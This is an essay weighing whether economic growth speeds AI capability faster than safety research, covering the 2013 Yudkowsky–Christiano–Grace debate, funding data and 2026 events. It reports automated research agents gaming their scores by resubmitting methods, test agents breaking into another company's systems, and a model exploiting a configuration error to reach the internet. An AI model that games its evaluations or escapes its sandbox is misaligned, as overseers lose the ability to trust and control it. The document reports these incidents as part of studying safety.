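Extra computing power can put safety at a disadvantage even if both fields parallelise equally well. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, progress in AI software depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, with a combined exponent of 0.6. Doubling both raises progress by 52%, and doubling only the researchers raises it by 23%. If safety researchers had no use for the extra computing power, then by the time AI arrived they would again have made only 81% of the progress they would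 have made without the doubling. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on large AI systems, so this assumption is less realistic than it was in 2013.

So far the model assumes that research never gets harder as a field advances. Suppose instead that safety research slows in proportion to how much people have already discovered. Total progress then rises with the square root of the effort, so growth still does harm, but less, because people achieve 90% of the original progress instead of 81%.

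### Grace's reply

Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions, but she thought growth would make research more serial, whereas he thought it would make research more parallel. If the population is stable, growth lets each person get more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do, in sequence, work that several people would otherwise have shared. She saw no obvious reason why a more productive economy would have many more AI researchers at a given time. Each researcher would in effect have worked for longer before a newcomer without their knowledge took over.

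She compared this to slowing down time, because driverless cars and better coffee lids give researchers more hours to think. She suspected growth seems to speed up time only because people picture everyone else working faster and forget that they would work faster too.

We can add her point to the model by supposing that every researcher in both fields works v times as fast. Dangerous AI arrives in 1/v of the time, safety research goes v times as fast, and the two changes cancel:

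v × (1/v) = 1

The same is true in Soares's example. If everyone works 10% faster, dangerous AI is 23.6 years away instead of 26, but the 25-year problems take 22.7 years, so people still solve them in time. If growth instead adds 10% more people to both fields, and the capability exponent is 0.8, AI arrives in 24.1 years. The serial problems still take 25 years, so people solve them too late.

Grace's reply therefore rules out the harm that Yudkowsky feared, but it doesn't show that growth is good for safety. Growth would be good for safety only if safety work gained more than capability work from longer effective careers. This could be true if safety researchers take longer to learn their subject. Suppose that careers last 40 years, and that newcomers need 10 years' worth of learning in safety but only two in capabilities. A safety researcher then has 30 productive years and a capability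 researcher has 38.

If everyone works and learns 25% faster, a career includes what used to take 50 years of training and work. The safety researcher now does 40 years' worth of productive work, up 33%, and the capability researcher does 48, up 26%. Safety research is therefore modestly further along, by about 6%, when dangerous AI arrives. If capability work took longer to learn than safety work, safety research would instead be less far along by a similar amount.

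Grace also noted that growth might speed up some activities without helping people to think or prepare. She said this seemed "not obviously true" and would in any case be a different argument. That argument is probably the best way to rescue Yudkowsky's conclusion. Better tools help an engineer run more tests, but they may help a theorist less. If growth makes capability researchers 25% faster and safety researchers only 10% faster, and staffing stays the same, the amount of safety research done before AI arrives will be 88% of what it would have been without the extra growth.

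History doesn't support her assumption that the number of researchers stays about the same. According to Jones, research employment of all kinds grew by 3.2% a year in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and by 2.1% a year between 2002 and 2014. In 15 countries of the European Union it grew by more than 3% a year in both periods. These rates are far higher than population growth. In rich countries, people have moved into research from other work, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind when he said a wealthier planet would have more AI researchers.

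But research also causes growth, so we can't tell from the figures how many researchers an economy would gain by growing faster for some other reason. In practice, growth probably brings both more researchers and faster ones. If each effect accounts for half of a doubling in research effort (a factor of 1.41 each), the 81% in the original example becomes 90%.

### Christiano's five premises

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many premises being true at once. He listed five and said he didn't see how anyone could give any of them more than an even chance. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

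| Premise | Yudkowsky's odds in favour | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI matters most for the future | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83% to 91% |
| 2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work is already under way | None; he thought it irrelevant | |
| 3. The result depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI's goals stay stable | 2:1 to 4:1, for 3 and 4 together | 67% to 80% |
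| 4. Compared with capability work, that theory is hard mainly because it is serial | Included above | |
| 5. A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI work is | 10:1 or better | 91% or more |

Christiano put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Multiplying the probabilities implied by Yudkowsky's odds gives between about 50% and 66%, if we take 10:1 for the fifth.

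Christiano expected a one-year boost to do 0.002% harm if the whole story were true. He gave the story a 1% chance, so his expected loss was 0.00002%. He also guessed that a permanent 1% rise in productivity would make the future 0.1% worse, which is compatible with the model. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.8, 1% more workers means 0.3% less safety progress, which would make the future 0.1% worse if each 1% of lost safety progress made it a third of a per cent worse.

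If we keep Christiano's 0.002% but use Yudkowsky's odds, the expected loss is about 0.001%. That is at least fifty times Christiano's figure. It is also ten times the most that the same boost could gain by reducing risks from outside human affairs, using Christiano's limit of 0.01% a year for those risks. So the likelihood of the story affects whether growth does more harm than good, as well as how much its effects matter.

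Yudkowsky was right that the second premise doesn't matter for a permanent change in the workforce, because the formula doesn't include the number of years until AI. But it does matter for a temporary boost. Christiano imagined adding a million knowledge workers to the economy for one year and then removing them. He said this would make AI work more parallel only if people were doing a large part of the relevant work that year, which he doubted.

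Suppose the extra people double both AI workforces for a year, with the same exponents as before. If dangerous AI was 50 years away, safety research ends up 0.65% behind where it would otherwise have been, compared with 6.5% if dangerous AI was five years away. Christiano's objection was therefore reasonable in 2013 but is weaker now, because far more of the relevant work is happening today.

He had more success with the third and fourth premises. He listed several other ways in which AI might turn out well or badly. There might be two approaches to AI, one good and one bad, with chance deciding which one people try. Or there might be many approaches, so that people have to think ahead about which are safe. In most of these cases the serial argument doesn't apply, and in some of them more people working in parallel would help. If ten promising theories each have an independent 10% chance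 of being right, one researcher who tries one theory has a 10% chance of success. Ten researchers who each try a different theory have a 65% chance that at least one works, even if none of them finishes any sooner.

He also compared AI to a dam. Even if a dam's safety depends mainly on whether engineers understand it before they build it, he thought it would be ridiculous to conclude that hiring more people makes this understanding less likely. This is a good objection to a general claim that larger projects are less safe. It is less convincing for AI, because developers can get a system to work without understanding why it does, and dam builders usually can't.

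### Does a long list of premises mislead?

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's method could make almost anything look unlikely. Someone could list many steps supposedly needed for a Moon landing, give each a modest probability and conclude that the landing was impossible. Some steps would be unnecessary, and the list would omit other routes to the same result. People would also forget that the later steps become more likely once the first few have happened. Yudkowsky called this the "unpacking fallacy" and thought Christiano had committed it by listing the third and fourth premises separately.

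Christiano denied that it was a fallacy. He said Yudkowsky had described one specific chain of events, while the opposite covers every other way things could go, so it doesn't naturally break down into a chain of its own. He added that most events that happen really were unlikely beforehand, just as the winning lottery number was. He might have trusted long chains of reasoning more if people who relied on them had a good record of prediction, but he knew of nobody with this view of AI who did.

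Another commenter looked for evidence in psychology. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes, although the two mean the same thing. Doctors at Stanford made a similar mistake about a patient. These results support part of Yudkowsky's complaint, since people seem to underrate possibilities that nobody spells out. But the experiments were about lists of alternatives, and the commenter found none that tested what happens when people break one story into many necessary steps. Someone else pointed out that the experiments show only that people give inconsistent answers, not which way of asking is better.

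We can estimate how much the length of the list mattered. Giving each of five premises a 40% chance produces Christiano's 1%. Yudkowsky's shorter list removes the second premise and combines the third and fourth, and three premises at 40% give about 6%. The rest of the gap, from 6% to 50% or more, comes from their disagreement about AI, not from unpacking.

Yudkowsky, however, wanted to know the sign of the effect, which even a small probability can settle. He argued that the important question is whether safety or capability work parallelises better, and that the case for safety is weaker. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safety exponent is 0.3 lower, a 2% chance that it is 0.3 higher and a 93% chance that the exponents are equal. Doubling both workforces then reduces expected safety progress by about 0.5%. The harm is slight, and Christiano thought that fewer wars alone would outweigh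 it many times over. Yudkowsky accepted that other effects of growth could reverse the sign.

### How much depends on a sudden takeoff

The model counts only the safety work that people finish before capability research reaches its threshold. That makes sense if there is what Yudkowsky calls a local FOOM, a sudden takeoff by a single AI system, because nobody could correct the system afterwards. He asked Christiano whether their dispute came down to how likely a local FOOM was.

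To a large extent it did. Christiano thought a very fast, local takeoff was fairly unlikely. Yudkowsky thought any civilisation that spreads between galaxies would almost certainly do so through some self-improving agent, whose goals would decide what happened next. Christiano replied that such a civilisation would also build nanotechnology, and that nobody concludes from this that the type of nanotechnology settles the value of the future. Important events could come before or after the first powerful AI, and how people built it could matter too.

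If AI develops more gradually, safety researchers can keep working after the first dangerous systems appear and learn from those systems' mistakes. Suppose they would do as much useful work after the threshold as they had originally done before it, and that growth doesn't change the later work. Losing 19% of the earlier work would then reduce the total by only about 9%. Growth's other effects on people's decisions would also have more time to matter.

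Yudkowsky said that other people at his institute disagreed with one another about local takeoff, and he wanted to discuss the rest separately. He also raised the possibility that gradual, worldwide takeoffs are nearly always hopeless, in which case only sudden ones would be relevant to what people should do. Christiano asked why a tiny effect in an unlikely scenario should outweigh the effects of growth in all the others. That is a strong reply unless gradual takeoffs are hopeless, which Yudkowsky didn't argue in the exchange.

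More recent estimates fall between the two positions. Forethought estimates a 57% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, at least three years' worth of progress will happen within one year, and about an 18% chance that at least ten years' worth will. Its simulation assumes that developers never pause to check for safety. Even at that speed, people would have months rather than hours to respond, but safety work done beforehand would still be much more valuable than work done during those months.

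### How well research divides among many people

Economists have tried to measure how much extra research resources speed up discovery. Some of the gain is lost when teams duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and found an average exponent of about 0.2, which means that doubling the resources speeds up discovery by only about 15%.

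They also found signs of publication bias, and the estimates varied with the method. Studies that measured resources by the amount of labour tended to find a higher exponent, which is relevant here because θ is about workers. Studies of only rich countries tended to find a lower one. The average covers research in general, so AI could be quite different.

Duplication is easy to confuse with ideas getting harder to find. Jones reports that researchers in the 2010s had to put in 18 times as much effort as in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The lack of acceleration doesn't show that θ was 0, because the later improvements were harder than the earlier ones. With the original workforce, progress might almost have stopped.

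In Forethought's model, the exponent of 0.6 falls to 0.3 for AI itself when only the number of researchers increases, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6, because computing power for experiments stays fixed. Thirty times as many researchers would then make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while the same number of researchers thinking thirty times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast. This fits the implication of Grace's argument that making researchers faster speeds up progress much more than adding researchers.

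These figures are rough guesses, and Forethought admits massive uncertainty in all its parameters. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained of seeing no justification for the parallel labour figure, and worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a similar equation, in which an exponent of at most 1 applies to researchers and computing power together. This seems sensible, since duplicating an experiment can waste as much effort as duplicating a paper.

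Better data on AI progress wouldn't necessarily reveal θ. Researchers often estimate a different quantity, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. This quantity combines the effect of duplication with the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Forethought's central value of 1.2 for r comes from a θ of 0.6, but a θ of 0.3 would give the same r if ideas got harder to find half as quickly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which range from below 1 to above 1 and are based on poor measurements.

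In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that θ is constant, because a constant exponent would let a large enough workforce make any amount of progress in ten minutes. Engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity, for example, must find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers can remove the waiting. He argues that the number of researchers a field can use at any moment is limited, and that the limit depends on the field's tools for dividing up work and combining the results. A good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once.

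Trammell also explains why capability work is less parallel than it looks. Training an AI system involves long sequences of calculations, each of which must wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as their numbers grow.

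If θ falls as a field fills up, the comparison depends partly on how crowded each field is. A commenter made a version of this point in 2013, arguing that semiconductor research already had plenty of money and had probably used up most of the gains from working in parallel, while safety research had hardly begun to use them. Extra workers might therefore speed up safety work more, even if it is more serial by nature. Another commenter said that peer review and similar institutions already let many people share naturally serial work, and had helped mathematicians explore new areas quite quickly.

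The standard examples of serial work aren't entirely serial either. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, repeats two of Soares's examples: Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Einstein took about eight years to develop his theory, and it is hard to believe that eight people of his ability could have done it in one. But he relied on Marcel Grossmann for much of the mathematics. Grothendieck worked with a large seminar in Paris, and Jean Dieudonné helped him write up the results.

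The serial argument depends entirely on the difference between the exponents for safety and capability work, but none of the estimates gives the two separately. If both exponents lie between 0.2 and 0.6, they differ by at most 0.4, and either could be the larger. Doubling both workforces would then leave safety progress, relative to capability progress, at between 76% and 132% of what it would have been. Increasing both by 1% would change it by at most 0.4%.

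An experiment could narrow this range. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. His example, training a small language model more efficiently, is a capability problem. Researchers could also give the same groups a safety problem, such as finding a hidden flaw in a model, and see whether extra agents help as much. The result would apply only to safety problems that people already know how to score, while Yudkowsky was most worried about problems that nobody knows how to state.

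## Where extra money, researchers and computing power go in AI today

In 2013 Yudkowsky assumed that a richer world would put more people and money into both AI safety and AI capability research, while Grace doubted that it would employ many more researchers at any one time. Neither had much data, because the safety field barely existed. Figures now exist for both kinds of research, but those for safety are much less reliable.

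### Money and people

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the computing power that AI companies use. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up their capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The four firms spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, and they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. These totals overstate the money going into research, because some of it pays for Amazon's warehouses and many of the data centres serve ordinary customers.

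The AI laboratories' accounts are a better guide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that, according to one leading laboratory's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include both safety and capability research, and we can't tell how much went to each.

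Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, estimates that philanthropic funding for AI safety was $110 million to $130 million in 2024. It also counts about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, 600 of them technical researchers. That count covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many people in universities and large companies. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which includes those people.

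Governments pay for some safety work too. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American equivalent in 2024.

The laboratories themselves probably spend the most on safety, but they don't publish the figures in a comparable form. In Gan's model, a laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety. For Anthropic, at the rate it was spending on computing in early 2026, that would be about $900 million a year, more than seven times the philanthropic total. Moving one percentage point of its computing budget to safety would provide more money than all the grants of 2024.

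The two sides have been growing at very different rates.

| | Latest figure | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four firms | $210 billion in one quarter | 84% |
| Anthropic's computing costs | $8.95 billion in half a year | 284% |
| Technical safety staff | 600 | 21% |
| Other safety staff | 500 | 30% |
| US GDP at current prices | About $33 trillion a year | 6% |

The GDP growth rate comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose third-quarter figures appear in Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026). If capital spending had only kept pace with the economy, it would have risen about 6% instead of 84%. Safety staffing has also grown several times faster than the economy. General growth therefore explains little of the recent increase in either, and even less of the gap between them. Both have grown mostly because people decided to move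 resources into AI from other uses.

### How growth reaches capability work

Large technology firms used to pay for data centres out of their profits from advertising, software and cloud computing, which tend to rise with the economy. But in the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion their operations generated (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). This was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

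Firms that borrow or sell shares to build data centres depend on investors' beliefs about AI, which can change much faster than GDP. In a November 2026 survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The companies' customers were more confident. In a separate survey that summer, none of the 180 senior technology executives planned to cut their AI budgets, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

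The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell by more than 5.8% in October (Financial Express, *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, 2026). The four firms' spending plans for 2026 hardly changed. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late. Anthropic then sold $81.3 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, even though the Nasdaq 100 had fallen by another 4.4% in a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. So a modest fall in the market doesn't necessarily slow AI investment, at least within a few weeks.

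Extra money also has to buy chips, electricity and builders' time, which are scarce. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades, and that firms in some places couldn't find construction workers. A 1% rise in spending therefore buys less than 1% more computing power. A boom in house building would slow AI down slightly, because it would compete for the same electricians.

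### How growth reaches safety work

Much of the philanthropic money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology, and some of them own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 23.65 million shares in the November offering, for nearly $2 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and 80% of this sum, before tax, would equal about thirteen years of philanthropic funding for AI safety at the 2024 rate. Much of it may go to other causes, such as global health. But whatever reaches safety work will depend much more on the success of one AI company than on economic growth, and it will arrive after that company has built very capable systems.

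Tax revenue rises with output, so growth makes it easier to fund a government institute. But £100 million is less than 0.01% of the British government's annual spending, so funding on that scale depends far more on a minister's priorities than on the state of the public finances.

The laboratories' own spending depends on who controls them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, says that the law requires the company to balance its shareholders' profits against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

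Promises about safety spending don't always last. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Its revenue was growing quickly at the time, so a lack of money can't have been the reason.

We can add these routes to the earlier model of research. Suppose that making the economy 1% richer raises the resources for capability work by a% and those for safety work by b%. The safety progress that people make before dangerous AI arrives then changes by about:

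(b × θ_safety − a × θ_capability)%

With the earlier exponents of 0.5 and 0.8, the change is −0.3% if a and b are both 1. Business investment usually swings about three times as much as output over a boom and slump. If a is 3 to match and b stays at 1, the change is −1.9%. If a is 1 and b is 2, the change is +0.2%, in safety's favour. The change can therefore be positive or negative even when safety work is harder to divide among many people.

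No study appears to have estimated a or b. To do so, economists would need yearly figures from each laboratory that separate capability research, safety research and customer service, and complete records of grants and public budgets. They would also need changes in income that had nothing to do with AI. In 2021, for example, Apple let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, and Meta expected this to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. If Meta cut its AI research budget as a result, the size of the cut would be evidence about a. Similarly, changes in a donor's giving after sudden losses on investments outside AI would be evidence about b.

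### What happened in 2022

The slump of 2022 was mainly a fall in share prices. The Nasdaq 100 lost about a third of its value that year, while US output dipped slightly in the first half and then recovered. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had been rising quickly but levelled off at roughly $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, and Meta laid off 11,000 people. But in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI. By 2024 the four firms' capital spending had reached about $250 billion.

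Safety funding had a more sudden shock. By September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other work on the long-run future. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, temporarily paused most new commitments in this area. Its main backers held much of their wealth in shares of Meta and the software company Asana, and both stocks had fallen by more than half.

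The safety field still grew, from about 300 technical researchers in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. The slump therefore seems to have delayed both safety and capability work without stopping either. Safety was more exposed because it relied on so few donors, but its worst loss came from a fraud, which could also have happened in a boom. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, so the same fortune funded both kinds of work. We can't infer how either kind responds to ordinary growth from one episode with this many other causes.

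### When AI causes the growth

Economic growth increases AI spending, but in the United States AI spending is also a strong driver of growth. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, and business investment accounted for about half of this growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports an earlier estimate for the quarter, in which investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, while house building shrank.

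Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026)). But analysts at the Russian firm Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter, and the article reporting this concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back (Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026)).

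Imports of AI equipment don't reduce GDP. Statisticians subtract imports only to avoid counting foreign production as American. If a company imports $100 million of servers and installs them, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so GDP stays the same. If the company stores the servers instead, the $100 million is added to inventories, with the same result. An estimate that counts the investment but ignores the imports will therefore exaggerate how much AI adds to GDP.

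Other indirect effects make the true contribution hard to measure. Rising AI share prices have made wealthy households richer and encouraged them to spend, which adds to growth. But data centres take workers and materials from other projects, which reduces it. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, according to the National Memo's article. Early in 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics forecast a contribution of 0.4 points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to Slok's 1.3.

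The long-run effect of growth depends heavily on whether it comes from AI investment or reaches AI only indirectly. One percentage point of US growth is about $330 billion of output. The four firms' capital spending equals about 2.2% of US GDP, so if people spent the extra output in the usual proportions, that spending would rise by about $7 billion, or 1%. If the extra output consisted entirely of AI equipment and data centres, that spending would rise by 45%, even though GDP growth would be the same.

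Growth of the second kind also does less to shorten the period in which people are exposed to wars and other slow dangers. A new data centre adds to GDP as soon as it is built, but it advances the rest of the economy only when people use it to produce more or make discoveries. Slok had earlier emphasised how limited the productivity gains from AI were. Until larger gains arrive, an AI building boom brings most of the risks of faster AI and few of the benefits that Christiano expected from general growth.

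We can't use recent figures to show that growth drives AI. AI spending and GDP rose together in 2026, but part of the rise in GDP was the AI spending.

### Is safety work still serial theory?

Yudkowsky expected safety to depend on a long chain of mathematical insights. Researchers call this work agent foundations, the theory of how an intelligent agent should reason and keep its goals. It fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), while papers on attacking AI systems, defending them or limiting what they can do rose from 18% to 60%. Most of this newer work is experiments on language models, which different teams can run at the same time.

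The 2020 shares probably describe only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, so the exact size of the fall means little. A smaller share of a much larger field also needn't mean fewer people doing theory. The papers show what researchers have chosen to work on, which may not be what safety requires. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could reply that researchers have moved to the problems they can divide up and left unfinished the work that has to be done in sequence. The figures can't settle that, but they show that extra money and staff would mostly go into experiments today.

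AI systems can already do some of these experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to reduce, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way of training a small model and try it for about half an hour on a single chip. It would then receive a score and share the result with the other agents.

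The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five public tests. The mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement. The rules disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities. The researchers also hid one test from the agents to check whether a method had reduced the fault itself or only taught the model to pass the public tests.

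For all ten faults, the top method improved on the untrained model in the hidden test. The methods that the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and those 28 researchers received $150 an hour.

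The comparison was biased in the agents' favor. The researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the best automated method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised its score. But in a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests the agents needed little expert guidance on problems of this kind.

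An earlier experiment had a similar result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether AI could speed up safety research as much as it speeds up the development of new models. Nine copies of an older Claude model worked on how a weaker AI system can train a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers closed 23% in seven (Jengar, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*).

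AI has also sped up capability research. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. The laboratories hope for much larger gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI develop better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

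All these successes are on problems where a computer can score each attempt. Chen and colleagues worry that capability work has more such problems, so safety might improve more slowly. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI system has been working on its own for days. If each attempt took three days to test, five agents would need three months for the 150 attempts they made in two days. More agents would shorten this, but each would still have to wait for the others' tests to finish before learning from them. Slow experiments, rather than difficult theory, could then make safety research serial again.

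The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers caught this, but they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it. Such cheating is a particular problem for safety work, where people would rely on AI systems to find faults in AI systems.

### Computing power for both sides

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that computing power can now help safety research as well as capability research. But five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost at most $960 per fault, plus the use of a few chips, so any large laboratory could pay for thousands of such projects even if the economy didn't grow. It would still lack a supply of faults that someone has already described and learned to measure.

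Harder safety research needs much more computing power and has to compete for it. In its filing, Anthropic describes its computing power as one pool that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. A bigger pool helps safety and capability equally only if both make good use of the extra chips. Gan assumes that they don't. In Gan's model, capability research speeds up with the square root of the computing power it receives, but what people learn about safety depends only on safety's share of the total.

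In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Doubling the computing power throughout, but dividing it in the same proportions, would cut this to about 14 and a half months and leave a fifth less time for safety research. If safety research also sped up with the square root of its computing power, it would get exactly as far as in the original 18 months. The experiments on automated research support this assumption for faults that people can measure. For faults that people can't yet measure, it may be closer to the truth to assume that extra computing power doesn't speed up safety research.

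### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the third quarter of 2026, while the US economy grew at its fastest quarterly rate since late 2023. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company did this because AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because there were early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the company's threshold for critical hacking ability.

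Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed on 1 October after fixing weaknesses that its own agents had found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found flaws in its internal systems and said they hadn't verified the repairs to those flaws (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)).

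The companies made these decisions because of what their systems had done or could do, and none of the decisions followed a fall in income. The warnings would therefore probably have come at about the same level of AI development if the economy had grown faster or slower. But engineers need some calendar time to make the repairs.

We can use the earlier capability exponent of 0.8 to compare a pause with a recession. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away. A recession that cut the resources for capability work by 3% throughout would delay it by about 18 days. If those resources fell by 9%, because investment swings more than output, the delay would be about eight weeks. An 11-day pause at one company would delay it by 11 days at most, and by less if staff kept working on other things or a rival got there first. So a short pause at one company may delay the capability less than a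 serious recession would, but the recession would also put millions of people out of work and reduce the money for safety.

Amodei wrote in September that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Shrinking the economy would delay a capability from two years away to three only if resources for capability work fell by about 40% and stayed there. Companies or governments could instead agree to the same delay and spend the time on safety.

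It is uncertain whether they will. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own. After the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, whatever the commercial or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic has not yet had to keep that promise while a rival pulled ahead.

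## Models in which richer societies spend more on safety

How much a society spends on safety is partly a choice, and people may choose differently as they get richer. Several economists have modeled this choice. In their models, growth at first makes catastrophe more likely, and later leads people to pay to prevent it.

### What staying alive is worth

Most of this work starts from Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016). Someone who is already rich gains little from a second car but a lot from ten more years of life. Jones therefore argued that people will want to spend a growing share of their income on staying alive.

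He measured how well off a person is in a given year with this utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive at all, and γ (gamma) is the curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar by three quarters. If γ is 1, the last term becomes ln c.

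To see how much people would give up for safety, we can express the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

As people get richer, this value rises without limit if γ is above 1 and levels off if γ is below 1. Consumption in the table is in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living, and people today are assumed to consume nine times that level.

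| γ | Value of a year of life today | When consumption has doubled | When it has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 years of consumption | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 35.0 |

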